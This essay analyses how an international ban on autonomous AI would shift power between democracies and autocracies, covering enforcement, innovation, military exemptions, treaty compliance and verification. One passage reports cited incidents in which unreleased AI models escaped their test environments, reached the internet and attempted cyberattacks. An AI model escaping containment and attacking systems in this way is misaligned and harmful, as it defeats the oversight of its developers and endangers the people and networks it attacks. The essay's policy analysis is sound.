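How the harm divides is harder to guess, and it differs widely between two of Wolford and Rider's examples. In the eleventh century, smugglers on the border between the Chinese Song dynasty and the Khitan Liao empire deprived both treasuries of tax, so the two sides shared the loss roughly equally. In 1914, members of the Serbian government helped to arm the men who assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and that violation mostly harmed Austria-Hungary.

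Criminals using autonomous AI over the internet could resemble either. A government with few legal constraints might quietly tolerate a gang as long as it attacked only foreigners. Democracies would find such a bargain harder to make and to hide. They also tend to be richer and to have more open networks, which makes them attractive targets for criminals anywhere. If so, illegal AI in an autocracy would do much of its damage abroad, whereas most of the damage from illegal AI in a democracy would be domestic. This is probably the best argument that uneven enforcement would shift power toward autocracies. But it also means that democracies would benefit whenever an autocracy enforced the ban strictly, since they would otherwise be the victims.

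Losing control of a very powerful system would be a different kind of harm. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, calls it a public cost, because an AI that nobody controls threatens its developer as much as the developer's rivals. The essay summarises a game-theoretic paper by Roussel and colleagues, in which the cost of losing control can exceed the benefit of winning the race. If that cost is high enough, even a purely selfish government prefers a moratorium. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, describe recent incidents in which unreleased models escaped from their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. Those models belonged to the leading companies, and a group hiding from the police would presumably take fewer precautions.

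A catastrophe on that scale would leave countries with little power to compare. But fear of one could narrow the enforcement gap. In Wolford and Rider's model, a government polices harder when more of the harm would fall on its own country, and any government that took this danger seriously would expect a great deal of harm at home. An American president who took it seriously would be unlikely to suspend enforcement the way Trump did with the TikTok law.

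### Copying and buying

A rival might also buy or steal what an illegal laboratory had made. Rivals already buy American AI inputs through legal trade. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories buy training data built by American firms and use it in their own models, and argues that existing American law could stop the sales. A laboratory breaking the law would have fewer lawful customers, and if a foreign intelligence service stole its model, it could not easily report the theft to the police.

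Suppose the lax country can use 20 percent of its 5 points of illegal capability, while its rival copies and uses 50 percent, and both suffer equal harm. The lax country gains 1 point and the rival gains 2.5, so the lax country falls 1.5 points behind. This would be a serious setback for a democracy with many illegal laboratories and poor security.

This scenario works only if the autocracy uses forbidden AI. If its government enforced the ban as tightly as the claim supposes, private buyers there would be arrested. Only the state could safely use the copied system, and it would then be a voluntary defector. But smuggled chips have lawful uses, so they could strengthen a rival that was obeying every rule.

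### The price of closing the gap

A democracy could shrink the gap by spending more on inspectors, informants and prosecutions. Leaving aside any foreign reaction, it would make sense to stop when the next prosecution would cost more than the domestic harm it would prevent. If officials judge this correctly, the violations they knowingly tolerate do less damage at home than it would cost to suppress them.

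The harm to civil liberties is harder to measure. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of their scheme, particularly the centralised data centres, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They answer that the threat of authoritarian rule would be much greater if superintelligence were built on the present path, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the most powerful technology in the world. They would also define the new powers narrowly and keep their use transparent. Their answer is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would find the surveillance harder to justify. If enough voters in a democracy felt that way, they might reject the powers, which would widen the enforcement gap again.

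### Retaliation, and China's refusal to come second

The effects described so far are small because little illegal capability would exist at first, but a rival's reaction could be much larger than the violation that caused it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that any international restraint on AI needs credible deterrence, with states expecting others to detect and punish violations, in extreme cases by using military force to disrupt a project. It adds that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would probably be frightened enough to punish violators.

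Force would be a desperate response to a violation by a private laboratory in California. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a preventive war against a power of similar strength would probably be extremely costly for the United States. The same applies to China. Leaving the treaty would be easier, but it would restart the race. On the invented scale, China would go from trailing by about 3 back to trailing by 30, in a race where American companies owned most of the world's chips. The paper on hardware guarantees adds that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a state that leaves gives up more safety. China would thus have good reasons to protest a minor violation but stay in the treaty. It would be less likely to stay if a large American company openly ignored the ban.

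China's leaders may also react to the American lead itself. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will refuse any agreement to slow AI development that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten to hold back China's AI, which they call "throttling", to bring China to a mutual deal. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), written after a Chinese model had matched OpenAI's o1, they also called international collaboration the rational American response.

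Chinese commentary gives their premise some support. The experts Qi interviewed thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China and preserve American technological dominance. A state-run newspaper chooses its experts, so their views are weak evidence of what Xi Jinping would sign, but they show how an American proposal could look from Beijing.

It would be hard to win Chinese support for an agreement that preserved the American lead, or Senate support for one that gave it up. Uneven enforcement would make a compromise harder to reach. If both sides accepted equal limits but American laboratories kept working illegally, Chinese officials could conclude that the agreement left China in second place in practice, whatever the White House said about its courts. Expecting this, they might insist on more intrusive inspections of American companies before signing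 anything. That demand would make sense only if they thought the illegal laboratories would make the United States stronger, or endanger China too.

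## Whether strict control slows innovation in autocracies

An autocracy that enforced the ban strictly might innovate less as a result. Officials who can close any laboratory overnight may also frighten the people who run lawful ones, and a government that watches its researchers closely may drive some of them abroad. If innovation fell far enough, the loss would cancel whatever the autocracy gained from better enforcement.

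### What the counterclaim has to show

Democracies and autocracies would both give up autonomous AI under the ban, so strict control would reduce China's relative power only if it also slowed work that the ban permits, such as tool AI, chip design or drug research. The slowdown would also have to be new, because China has censored its internet and disciplined its technology companies for years, and its present capability already reflects any slowdown those controls caused.

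A democracy that policed its laboratories just as strictly would also lose some lawful work. The autocracy would lose more only if it enforced the ban more strictly, or if its methods stopped more lawful work for each violation they prevented. The second possibility is plausible, because a Chinese company has little chance of overturning an official's decision in court.

Strict control would not have to slow innovation much to matter. On the invented scale used earlier, the United States loses 2 points from lax policing. China, which stands at 55 under the ban, would lose the same 2 points if strict control reduced its capability by 3.6 percent. This could happen gradually. If lawful technology in China would otherwise improve by 20 percent a year and strict control cut that to 19 percent, after five years it would be about 4 percent below where it would have been. Few studies of innovation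 could reliably detect an effect that small.

### Unclear rules and slow licences

The boundary between tool AI and autonomous AI is hard to draw, so companies would probably avoid building products near it. A coding assistant that writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again is clearly a tool if it stops after two minutes to ask what to do next, but it looks like an agent if it carries on for a day. A company that didn't know where officials would draw the line might cancel a version that ran for an hour, even if it was lawful.

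In a democracy, courts would eventually publish rulings that settled many such cases. A Chinese company would have to ask an official, whose successor might disagree. But officials can answer faster than courts, and Chinese AI developers already talk to their regulators informally. American companies would also worry about the strict liability that Aguirre proposes.

Licensing can hold up lawful work as well. China requires a licence for every commercial video game, and it issued none from late July 2021 until April 2022. Games remained legal, but small studios could not sell new ones. The registration system for generative AI has been much less of an obstacle. It took effect in August 2023, and the internet regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The same government runs both systems, so how much a licence slows an industry seems to depend heavily on whether the leadership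 wants that industry to grow.

Fear of investigation can also discourage lawful research in a democracy. From 2018, American agencies investigated scientists for concealing ties to China, although working with Chinese colleagues was legal. *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* examined the publication records of more than 113,000 scientists between 2015 and 2021. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive relative to those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. The drop was clearer in citations than in the number of papers, and it was larger in fields with more government health funding and more Chinese collaboration. The pandemic may explain part of the drop, since China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries. Even so, an American crackdown on illegal AI research could plausibly make lawful researchers more cautious too.

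### What China lost with Google

The best evidence that political control damages invention comes from China's loss of access to Google. Google closed its mainland search site in 2010 after a dispute with the government, and on 1 June 2014 the authorities blocked its remaining services without warning. People in China could still open most scientific websites and databases but had lost their main tool for searching them.

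Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, compared US patents by inventors in China, before and after China blocked Google in 2014, with similar patents by inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, who could still use it. If both groups would otherwise have developed in parallel, the block probably caused any new difference between them. The economic value of the Chinese inventions fell by about 8 percent relative to the others, or $57,000 per invention. Inventors in China also drew less on ideas from distant fields. Zheng and Wang think search engines help people understand unfamiliar subjects as well as find documents about them. The block had less effect on inventors with many collaborators, presumably because they could ask someone, and more effect on those in fields close to basic science.

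Academic research may have suffered more than patents did. *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024) compared economists in China with economists in neighbouring regions after Google withdrew. Output in China fell by about 28 percent and citations by about 30 percent, with larger drops among top scholars. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* (Kong, Lin and colleagues) found a large and lasting drop in the amount and quality of innovation at companies that relied on foreign knowledge, which also began to cite fewer foreign patents.

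All three results concern the same company leaving the same country, so they support one another less than they seem to. Anything else that hurt Chinese research in those years could have affected all three. But the damage was worst where people depended most on foreign information, and a general slump would not obviously produce that pattern.

A future ban would not cause this damage again, because Chinese researchers have already lost Google. To do similar harm, it would have to cut them off from something else, most likely foreign websites where programmers share code and model weights. A censor trying to keep out illegal models might block a whole site that also carried thousands of lawful ones. In January 2013, China blocked GitHub, the main site for sharing code, but restored access within days after Chinese programmers protested.

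The GitHub case suggests that Beijing can notice such damage and reverse it. An international ban would also reduce the need for blocking, because foreign sites would have to remove illegal models themselves. If they were slow to do so, Chinese censors would have to choose between letting some illegal models in and cutting lawful researchers off from useful code. An 8 percent loss like the one Zheng and Wang found would be more than twice the loss needed to cancel China's gain in the invented example, although patent value is only a rough guide to national capability.

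### Investment after the technology crackdown

Between 2020 and 2022, the Chinese government disciplined many of the country's largest technology companies. In February 2021, it issued antimonopoly guidelines for online platforms, partly to help smaller competitors. *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* found that the guidelines instead led to less venture capital and fewer start-ups in the markets they covered.

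The study used data from 2020 to 2022 to compare 41 industries where companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had been prominent with 127 where they had not. Platform Papers' *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship* reports that monthly investments in the 41 industries fell by 22.66 percent relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37 percent. Most of the decline was in early-stage funding. Investors in young companies often hope to sell them to a big platform, and the crackdown had made such sales less likely.

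These figures could overstate the loss to the country, because money that leaves one industry may go to another. Suppose investors put 100 a month into the exposed industries and 100 into the rest before the crackdown, then 90 and 116 after it. Investment in the exposed industries would have fallen by about 22 percent relative to the rest, but total investment would have risen from 200 to 206.

Venture funding in China reached a record $131 billion in 2021, according to South China Morning Post's *China venture funding hits record US$131 billion despite crackdown*, as investors moved from internet businesses to semiconductors, robotics and business software. Beijing wanted this shift. Some of the money was probably wasted, because so many investors were competing for the same few approved kinds of company that prices rose. Investors joked about "PPT companies", start-ups that consisted of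 a PowerPoint presentation, as The Japan Times (2022) reported.

Venture investment in China fell steeply after 2021. The crackdown may have contributed, so the record year doesn't show that it was harmless. But pandemic lockdowns, a collapse in the property market and American limits on investing in Chinese technology contributed to the fall, so it is poor evidence of how much harm the crackdown did.

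A ban on autonomous AI would probably move money in a similar way. Investors would avoid start-ups whose products might count as agents and look for companies that Beijing had clearly approved. China would lose relative power if the approved companies were worse than the ones investors avoided, or if investors concluded that officials might ban the next industry too and took their money abroad.

### Manus and the founders who left

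Beijing's treatment of the start-up Manus shows how far it will go to keep AI companies from leaving. Manus makes AI agents that can research a market or write software with little supervision, so its main product would be illegal under the ban. The company started in Wuhan and Beijing, and Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek after it launched its agent in March 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. In December Meta bought it for more than $2 billion.

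China's planning agency opened a security review the following month. By March 2026 the authorities had barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April the agency ordered the companies to undo the purchase, although Meta had already absorbed Manus's operations. The law firm O'Melveny's client note, *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), describes the order as a single sentence with no explanation. China had never before used its foreign investment security rules to reverse a completed deal. The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity, which suggested that moving the company to Singapore had made no difference.

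Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that China's decision to block the sale would have a chilling effect across the Chinese AI sector, and *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reported that technology founders were already feeling it. Founders who can't sell their company to a foreign buyer have fewer ways to get rich, and investors will pay less for a share in the company.

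Manus itself has done well so far. In August it announced that it would operate independently again, and on 8 October its parent company said it had raised more than $500 million, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent joined. By June, Manus's sales were running at about $500 million a year, five times the rate when Meta bought it. It was considering a structure incorporated in China that would let it list its shares in Hong Kong, though it would not start that process before 2027.

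The funding round shows that investors will still back a successful Chinese agent company after Beijing has cut off its best-known buyer. It is little evidence about companies that don't exist yet. Someone who wants to start an AI company in 2027 now knows that moving to Singapore after the product succeeds may be too late, and might leave China before writing any code. That loss would go unnoticed for years, and the company would never appear in a list of Chinese start-ups.

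Skilled people can leave a country quickly when its borders are open. Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 IT workers, roughly a tenth of the total, left in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. They were avoiding a war and conscription, and a ban on one kind of software would give people a much weaker reason to leave. An international ban would also make emigrating less attractive, because a founder who wanted to build agents could not legally do so in California either. The people most likely to leave would be those who did lawful work but disliked being watched.

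The Manus case also differs from a ban because Beijing valued autonomous AI and intervened to keep it in China. Under the ban, Beijing would have to close the company whose technology it had protected, and the engineers would need lawful work good enough to make them stay.

### Whether democracies invent more

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that free criticism helps societies correct their mistakes, which implies that democracies should innovate more than autocracies. Economists have tested this with patent data, and their results conflict. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) compared countries that changed their political system with those that did not, and found no direct benefit from democracy. *Does Democracy Spur Technological Innovation?* (Seo and Lee, 2024) found a benefit. It also reports that *The impacts of democracy on innovation* (Wang, Feng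 and colleagues) found one using later data and a different statistical method from the 2017 study. *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) found only a small indirect benefit.

| Study | Countries and period | Measure of innovation | Effect of democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 156, 1964–2010 | number, citations and originality of patents | no direct positive effect |
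| Wang and colleagues | 132, 1980–2017 | patent and trademark applications | positive |
| Yoon and colleagues | 121, 2000–2010 | US patents | small and indirect, through freer information |
| Seo and Lee | 101, 1997–2018 | US patents, checked against applications by residents | positive |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Seo and Lee object that Gao and colleagues did not use a statistical model designed for counts, such as the number of patents. They also point out that Wang and colleagues included applications by foreigners, who often file in a country just because they want to sell there.

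The estimates vary widely. In the simplest comparison, democracies had about 90 percent more US patents than otherwise similar autocracies. A model suited to count data reduced the gap to about 47 percent. Comparing each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as geography and culture, reduced it to about 6 percent. This last, small estimate is the best guide to the effect of democracy itself.

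Yoon and colleagues reached a similar estimate in a different way. They used press freedom to measure how easily people can find and exchange information, and estimated that a full change from autocracy to democracy would raise patents by about 5.9 percent through this channel, though the statistical support for that result is borderline. In one of their calculations, democracy also had a negative direct effect on patents, and the indirect benefits offset only about 16 percent of it.

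Neither number estimates the ban's effect on China. The most convincing of these methods rely on countries whose political systems changed, and China's score on the most widely used democracy scale has not changed since the 1970s. The counterclaim also concerns an autocracy that becomes somewhat stricter, a much smaller change than becoming or ceasing to be a democracy. If the full difference in press freedom changes patents by about 6 percent, the extra censorship needed to enforce a ban would probably reduce them by 1 or 2 percent at most. The Google studies give more reason for concern, because they measured a particular restriction and found a larger effect.

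### When the police are the customer

Political control can also create demand for new technology. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, uses records of government contracts, software releases and local unrest to study Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. After protests in an area, local authorities bought more of this software, and the purchases appear to have reduced later protests.

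The companies that won the contracts then became more innovative, producing about 50% more software products in the two years after a contract than in the two years before it. Some of these products were for private customers, and the companies also became more likely to export. Companies without contracts suffered no detectable harm.

One reason is that police forces supplied data as well as money. In a related study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that companies whose government contracts gave them access to more surveillance video later wrote more commercial software than companies whose contracts gave them less. Video from thousands of street cameras is useful for training a program to recognise faces, and private companies would struggle to collect it themselves.

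This is strong evidence that political control doesn't always slow technology, and it comes from AI, whereas most of the other studies cover patents in general. Facial recognition is tool AI, so the ban would not restrict this business. The ban might even expand it, since inspectors would need software to search data centre records for forbidden training runs. Democracies would buy such software too, but probably less of it.

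However, facial recognition may be an unusually favourable case. Police camera footage is much less useful for training a model that writes software or designs drugs, and such a model depends more on foreign research. Beraja and colleagues also compared companies within China, so their results can't show whether China as a whole invents more than it would under a freer government.

### Why the gap between Chinese and American models is hard to interpret

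Chinese models are not far behind American ones, which suggests that strict control does not badly damage AI research. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best public American ones. The real gap is probably larger, because the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released.

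American export controls could account for all of those months, even if autocracy caused no delay. As a rough calculation, suppose the computing power in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, and better methods cut the amount needed for a given result to a third each year. Together they amount to a twelvefold improvement each year. At that rate, a laboratory as skilled as its rival but with a quarter of the computing power would be a little less than seven months behind.

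Five American companies own about eight times as much AI computing power as all Chinese companies together, even counting smuggled chips. A laboratory with an eighth of its rival's computing power but equal skill would be about ten months behind. The total computing power companies own is only a rough guide to how much any laboratory can use for training, but on these figures Chinese researchers have done at least as well as one would expect given their hardware. Some of that success comes from studying American research and the output of American models, which makes it even harder to tell how innovative they would be on their own.

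Beijing, as well as Washington, has contributed to the chip shortage. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips instead. Any company that trained a worse model as a result was held back by a political decision, though the policy may help China later if it produces a strong domestic supplier.

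A ban could make it easier to see how much political control slows innovation. Under the MIRI draft's low cap, large companies in the United States and China would have far more chips than they needed to train the biggest lawful model. The United States would lose most of its advantage in training, although it could still run many more copies of its models. If Chinese tool AI then fell steadily behind, a shortage of chips would no longer be a good explanation.

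### Who would gain more from tool AI

Having the best AI model matters less to national power than using AI widely, according to Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country rises more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through its whole economy than by inventing it first or dominating the most glamorous new industry. This spread takes decades and depends on many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry.

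Ding's historical cases include the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in chemicals, but American industry did more to spread new machine tools across different kinds of factories, helped by its many practically trained mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in important parts of the electronics industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes partly to the faster spread of computers through the American economy.

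Ding's argument would be more relevant under a ban on autonomous AI. Neither side could lawfully win by building the most powerful agent, so more would depend on how many hospitals, factories and offices used the permitted tools well. He has argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than its inventions suggest. *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023) divides the indicators in a global index into those that measure producing new technology, where China's average rank was around 14th, and those that measure spreading it, where its average rank was around 47th.

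His figures mostly predate the present AI boom, and China now has some clear advantages. Its factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. In an Ipsos survey the same year, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. People in China may be less willing to criticise a technology their government promotes, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The central government has also set targets for adoption, and cities compete to subsidise it.

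The United States has more computing power to run tools, and its companies have long bought business software. Under Ding's theory, it would therefore probably have the advantage at first, though this is much less certain for the following ten years. The type of government alone doesn't determine how quickly technology spreads. Singapore has spread new technology quickly under a government that tolerates little opposition, while many democracies have been slow.

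An autocracy's method of enforcing the ban could greatly affect how many businesses adopt AI. A factory with 50 employees is unlikely to have AI lawyers or contacts at the regulator. If its owner feared that a scheduling assistant might count as an illegal agent, the safest choice would be not to buy one. Beijing could prevent most of this caution by certifying products and holding their suppliers responsible, as it already does with online platforms. The owner could then buy an approved assistant without worrying about the law.

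This approach would not catch people who ran downloaded models on their own computers. Catching them would require searches of ordinary businesses and homes, which would frighten many lawful users for every violator found. At first, while enforcement mainly meant controlling large companies and data centres, an autocracy could probably enforce the ban strictly without slowing much lawful innovation. Strict enforcement would slow innovation more as illegal systems came to need fewer chips, because to keep enforcing the ban much more strictly than democracies did, an autocracy would have to police the small firms whose use of tool AI it most needed to encourage.

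## Whether governments would keep to the ban in their own programmes

A government can stop every company and citizen from building autonomous AI and still build it in its own laboratories. One counterclaim is that these state programmes decide the balance of power, so it matters little how well each side polices private violators. The balance would then depend on which governments cheat, and an autocracy's advantage would come from keeping secrets.

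The counterclaim is largely right about scale. A successful criminal gang might afford a hundred H100 chips, whereas a government could hide thousands. A government could also build its own power supply, compel scientists to work for it and tell the police to stay away. Unlike a private violator, it could openly leave the treaty and use every chip in the country for forbidden work.

Some people in China and the United States already want a state programme. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, calls general AI a top priority in the Chinese Communist Party's technology planning. The Beijing city government and the science ministry, for example, backed an institute for general AI founded in 2020. But a contributor to the online discussion *Comprehensive up to date resources on the Chinese Communist* saw no centralised push and noted that officials talk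 more about industrial automation. In the United States, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, in USCC's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). All of this was public, so it is evidence of ambition more than of willingness to cheat. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but might be built once governments understood what was at stake.

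### Exemptions for national security

A government would not need to cheat if the treaty exempted its armed forces, and negotiators often agree to such exemptions. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI lets its members exempt national security. Even nuclear safeguards allow a country without nuclear weapons to withdraw uranium from inspection for use as submarine fuel.

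Such an exemption would make the defence ministry and the intelligence services the only lawful customers for autonomous AI. Companies that had built agents for offices and warehouses would offer them to the armed forces instead. Their engineers would need security clearances, and their results would become secret. Civilian researchers, journalists and foreign inspectors would see less of the most dangerous work than they do now. Because the remaining customers buy tools for weapons and espionage, more of that work would be aimed at those uses.

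The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A pause that stopped civilian but not military work could well be one of these, since it would give up the benefits of autonomous AI in medicine and business while keeping many of its dangers.

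Even a small military exemption could defeat the ban. Suppose the United States and China each set aside for their armed forces 5 percent of the chips that their largest companies owned at the end of 2025. The American armed forces would have about 700,000 H100-equivalents and the Chinese about 90,000, counting smuggled chips. At full capacity, the Chinese chips would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling on a training run in about three hours and Aguirre's much higher ceiling in about four months. The American chips would reach Aguirre's ceiling in a little over two weeks. An equal percentage would favour the side with more chips, for now the United States, so China would have good reason to refuse the exemption. The Pentagon would have good reason to oppose a treaty without one.

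Negotiators might try to exempt only defensive work, as the 1972 convention against biological weapons does by permitting research for protective purposes. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, saying it needed to understand the threat. American officials disagreed about whether the treaty allowed this, and the public learned of the project only when The New York Times reported it in September 2001. A defensive exemption for AI would be at least as hard to police, because an agent that can find weak points in its own country's networks can also find them in other countries' networks.

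### Whether autocracies break treaties more often

Many political scientists have thought that democracies keep their promises better, since voters and courts can punish leaders who break them. Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, tested this with a finer classification of autocracies than earlier studies used. Most types joined agreements about as readily as democracies and kept them about as well. The exception was what she calls bossism, where one person dominates the ruling party. Boss regimes signed more agreements than democracies and complied with fewer. Governments of every type were also more likely to sign agreements with a boss regime than with a democracy, and less likely to comply with them afterwards.

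China's likely compliance therefore depends on whether one person dominates its government. Political scientists long described its leadership as collective, which would put it among the autocracies that comply about as well as democracies do. Since Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, many have described his rule as personal. An American negotiator who took Chyzh's results at face value would have trusted China more in 2005 than in 2026, and a Chinese negotiator might wonder whether the United States would now comply less too.

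But these results are averages, and a ban on a leading military technology would put more at stake than most agreements do. The Soviet Union had a fairly collective leadership in the 1970s, yet it secretly broke the treaty on biological weapons on an enormous scale. Vladimir Putin's Russia fits the pattern better, since the United States accused it in 2014 of testing a missile banned by a 1987 treaty.

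Democracies abandon agreements too, though they usually do it openly. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Open withdrawal at least warns the other side. A government that wanted autonomous AI badly enough could withdraw from the ban in the same way, and this would not depend on its police or its secrecy.

Schmid's *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation* describes a newer project, a survey experiment with 2,000 senior bureaucrats who carry out treaties in ten countries, some democratic and some autocratic. Each sees hypothetical treaties that differ in subject, the values they represent, enforcement and how well other countries comply. The researchers expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more, particularly with agreements on social and political reform. They expect a smaller difference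 when an agreement is technical, respects national autonomy and has the support of most autocracies. An AI ban would be technical, but inspections of military data centres would intrude on national autonomy. Schmid's summary gives only these predictions and no results.

Even if such a survey produced results, it might miss the decisions that matter most, because a handful of political and military leaders can order a secret weapons programme without telling the officials who negotiated the treaty.

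### What an inspector could tell apart

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied 24 technologies with both military and civilian uses to learn why governments manage to control some and not others. They found that two properties mattered. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. This depends on what the technology looks like, how people make it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

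If military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, inspectors need a closer look to detect cheating. If the technology is widespread, a closer look also reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty, such as how another weapon works.

| | Few uses | Many uses throughout the economy and the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: the fewest obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: limited inspections can be enough |
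| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: needs intrusive inspections, which states can usually tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

A ban on autonomous AI seems hard to verify in military programmes. The same chips can run a weather forecast, a chatbot or a drone's flight planner, and an operator can switch between them in minutes. An inspector who watched a military data centre closely enough to find forbidden work might also learn how the air force plans its missions. Autonomy is especially hard to inspect because it depends on how people use a model. The same model is a tool when an officer decides whether to follow its plan and an agent when it carries out the plan itself. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is also hard to verify, because a rival government can't easily check how an officer reached a decision.

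A ban on very large training runs would have better prospects. Few organisations carry them out, and they need thousands of chips working together, so in that respect they are more like uranium enrichment than drones. Engineers are also working on chips that could confirm what kind of job they are running without revealing the data. If that works, governments could detect more while disclosing less. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone decides whether an agreement succeeds. Their theory sets aside politics and the balance of power, which can wreck an agreement on easily inspected missiles or rescue one on something harder to inspect.

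### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best-documented case of an autocracy secretly cheating on a ban. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but gave nobody the power to inspect laboratories. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its programme.

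Much of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, which Moscow set up in 1973 and 1974 and presented as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The programme, including the military's own institutes, employed as many as 60,000 people at its height, by some estimates. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make germs that resisted antibiotics. A factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production, according to Ken Alibek, who had run it.

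Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but could not establish its size. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among them until his team visited the city after the Soviet collapse. In 1994 the team reported that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound on a single day.

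The details came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, about fifteen years after the expansion began. Britain and the United States then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to allow visits to Soviet sites, where their inspectors were obstructed. Alibek, by then Biopreparat's deputy head, visited American sites in December 1991. He had believed that the Americans were cheating too, but found no sign of it. He left for the United States in 1992, the same year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed.

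The programme seems to have brought Moscow little usable power. A secret weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. The Soviet Union never fought the kind of war in which it might have used its biological weapons, and it already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Secrecy also hindered the science. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) argues that keeping research groups apart, along with political interference, made it hard for Soviet scientists to build on one another's knowledge. Still, in a war the Soviet Union would have had weapons for which the United States was badly prepared because it had obeyed the treaty.

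The United States did not fully comply either. The CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after Nixon ordered its destruction. The quantity was tiny compared with what the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk could make, and elected politicians exposed it within about five years, in a 1975 Senate investigation.

A secret AI programme would differ from the Soviet germ weapons programme mainly in becoming useful sooner. Germ weapons sit in storage until a war, but autonomous AI could break into foreign networks, sort through intercepted messages or design other weapons from its first day, and its owners would not have to reveal that they had it. A secret programme could therefore strengthen a country's spies and weapons designers, but it could hardly transform the economy, because too many people would see the AI if it spread through factories and offices.

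### How outsiders would look for a secret AI programme

Scher and colleagues name two main threats to their draft agreement, which are countries that never join and members that run covert projects to build superintelligence. They expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They would therefore have American and Chinese intelligence agencies look for each other's chips rather than rely on governments' own declarations. The agencies would use sales records, satellite images, electricity use and informants, and could demand inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well this would work. Leaders might one day have to choose between living with the risk of a secret project and cancelling the agreement so that they can build superintelligence themselves.

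A government has several ways to defeat such a search that private violators mostly lack. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that drones need access to a country's airspace and power monitoring needs help from its electricity companies, while satellites need no permission from the country below. The best visual clue to a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents is its cooling equipment. Such a centre would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a row of large cooling towers would look odd. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A government that wanted to hide its chips could put them inside a large factory.

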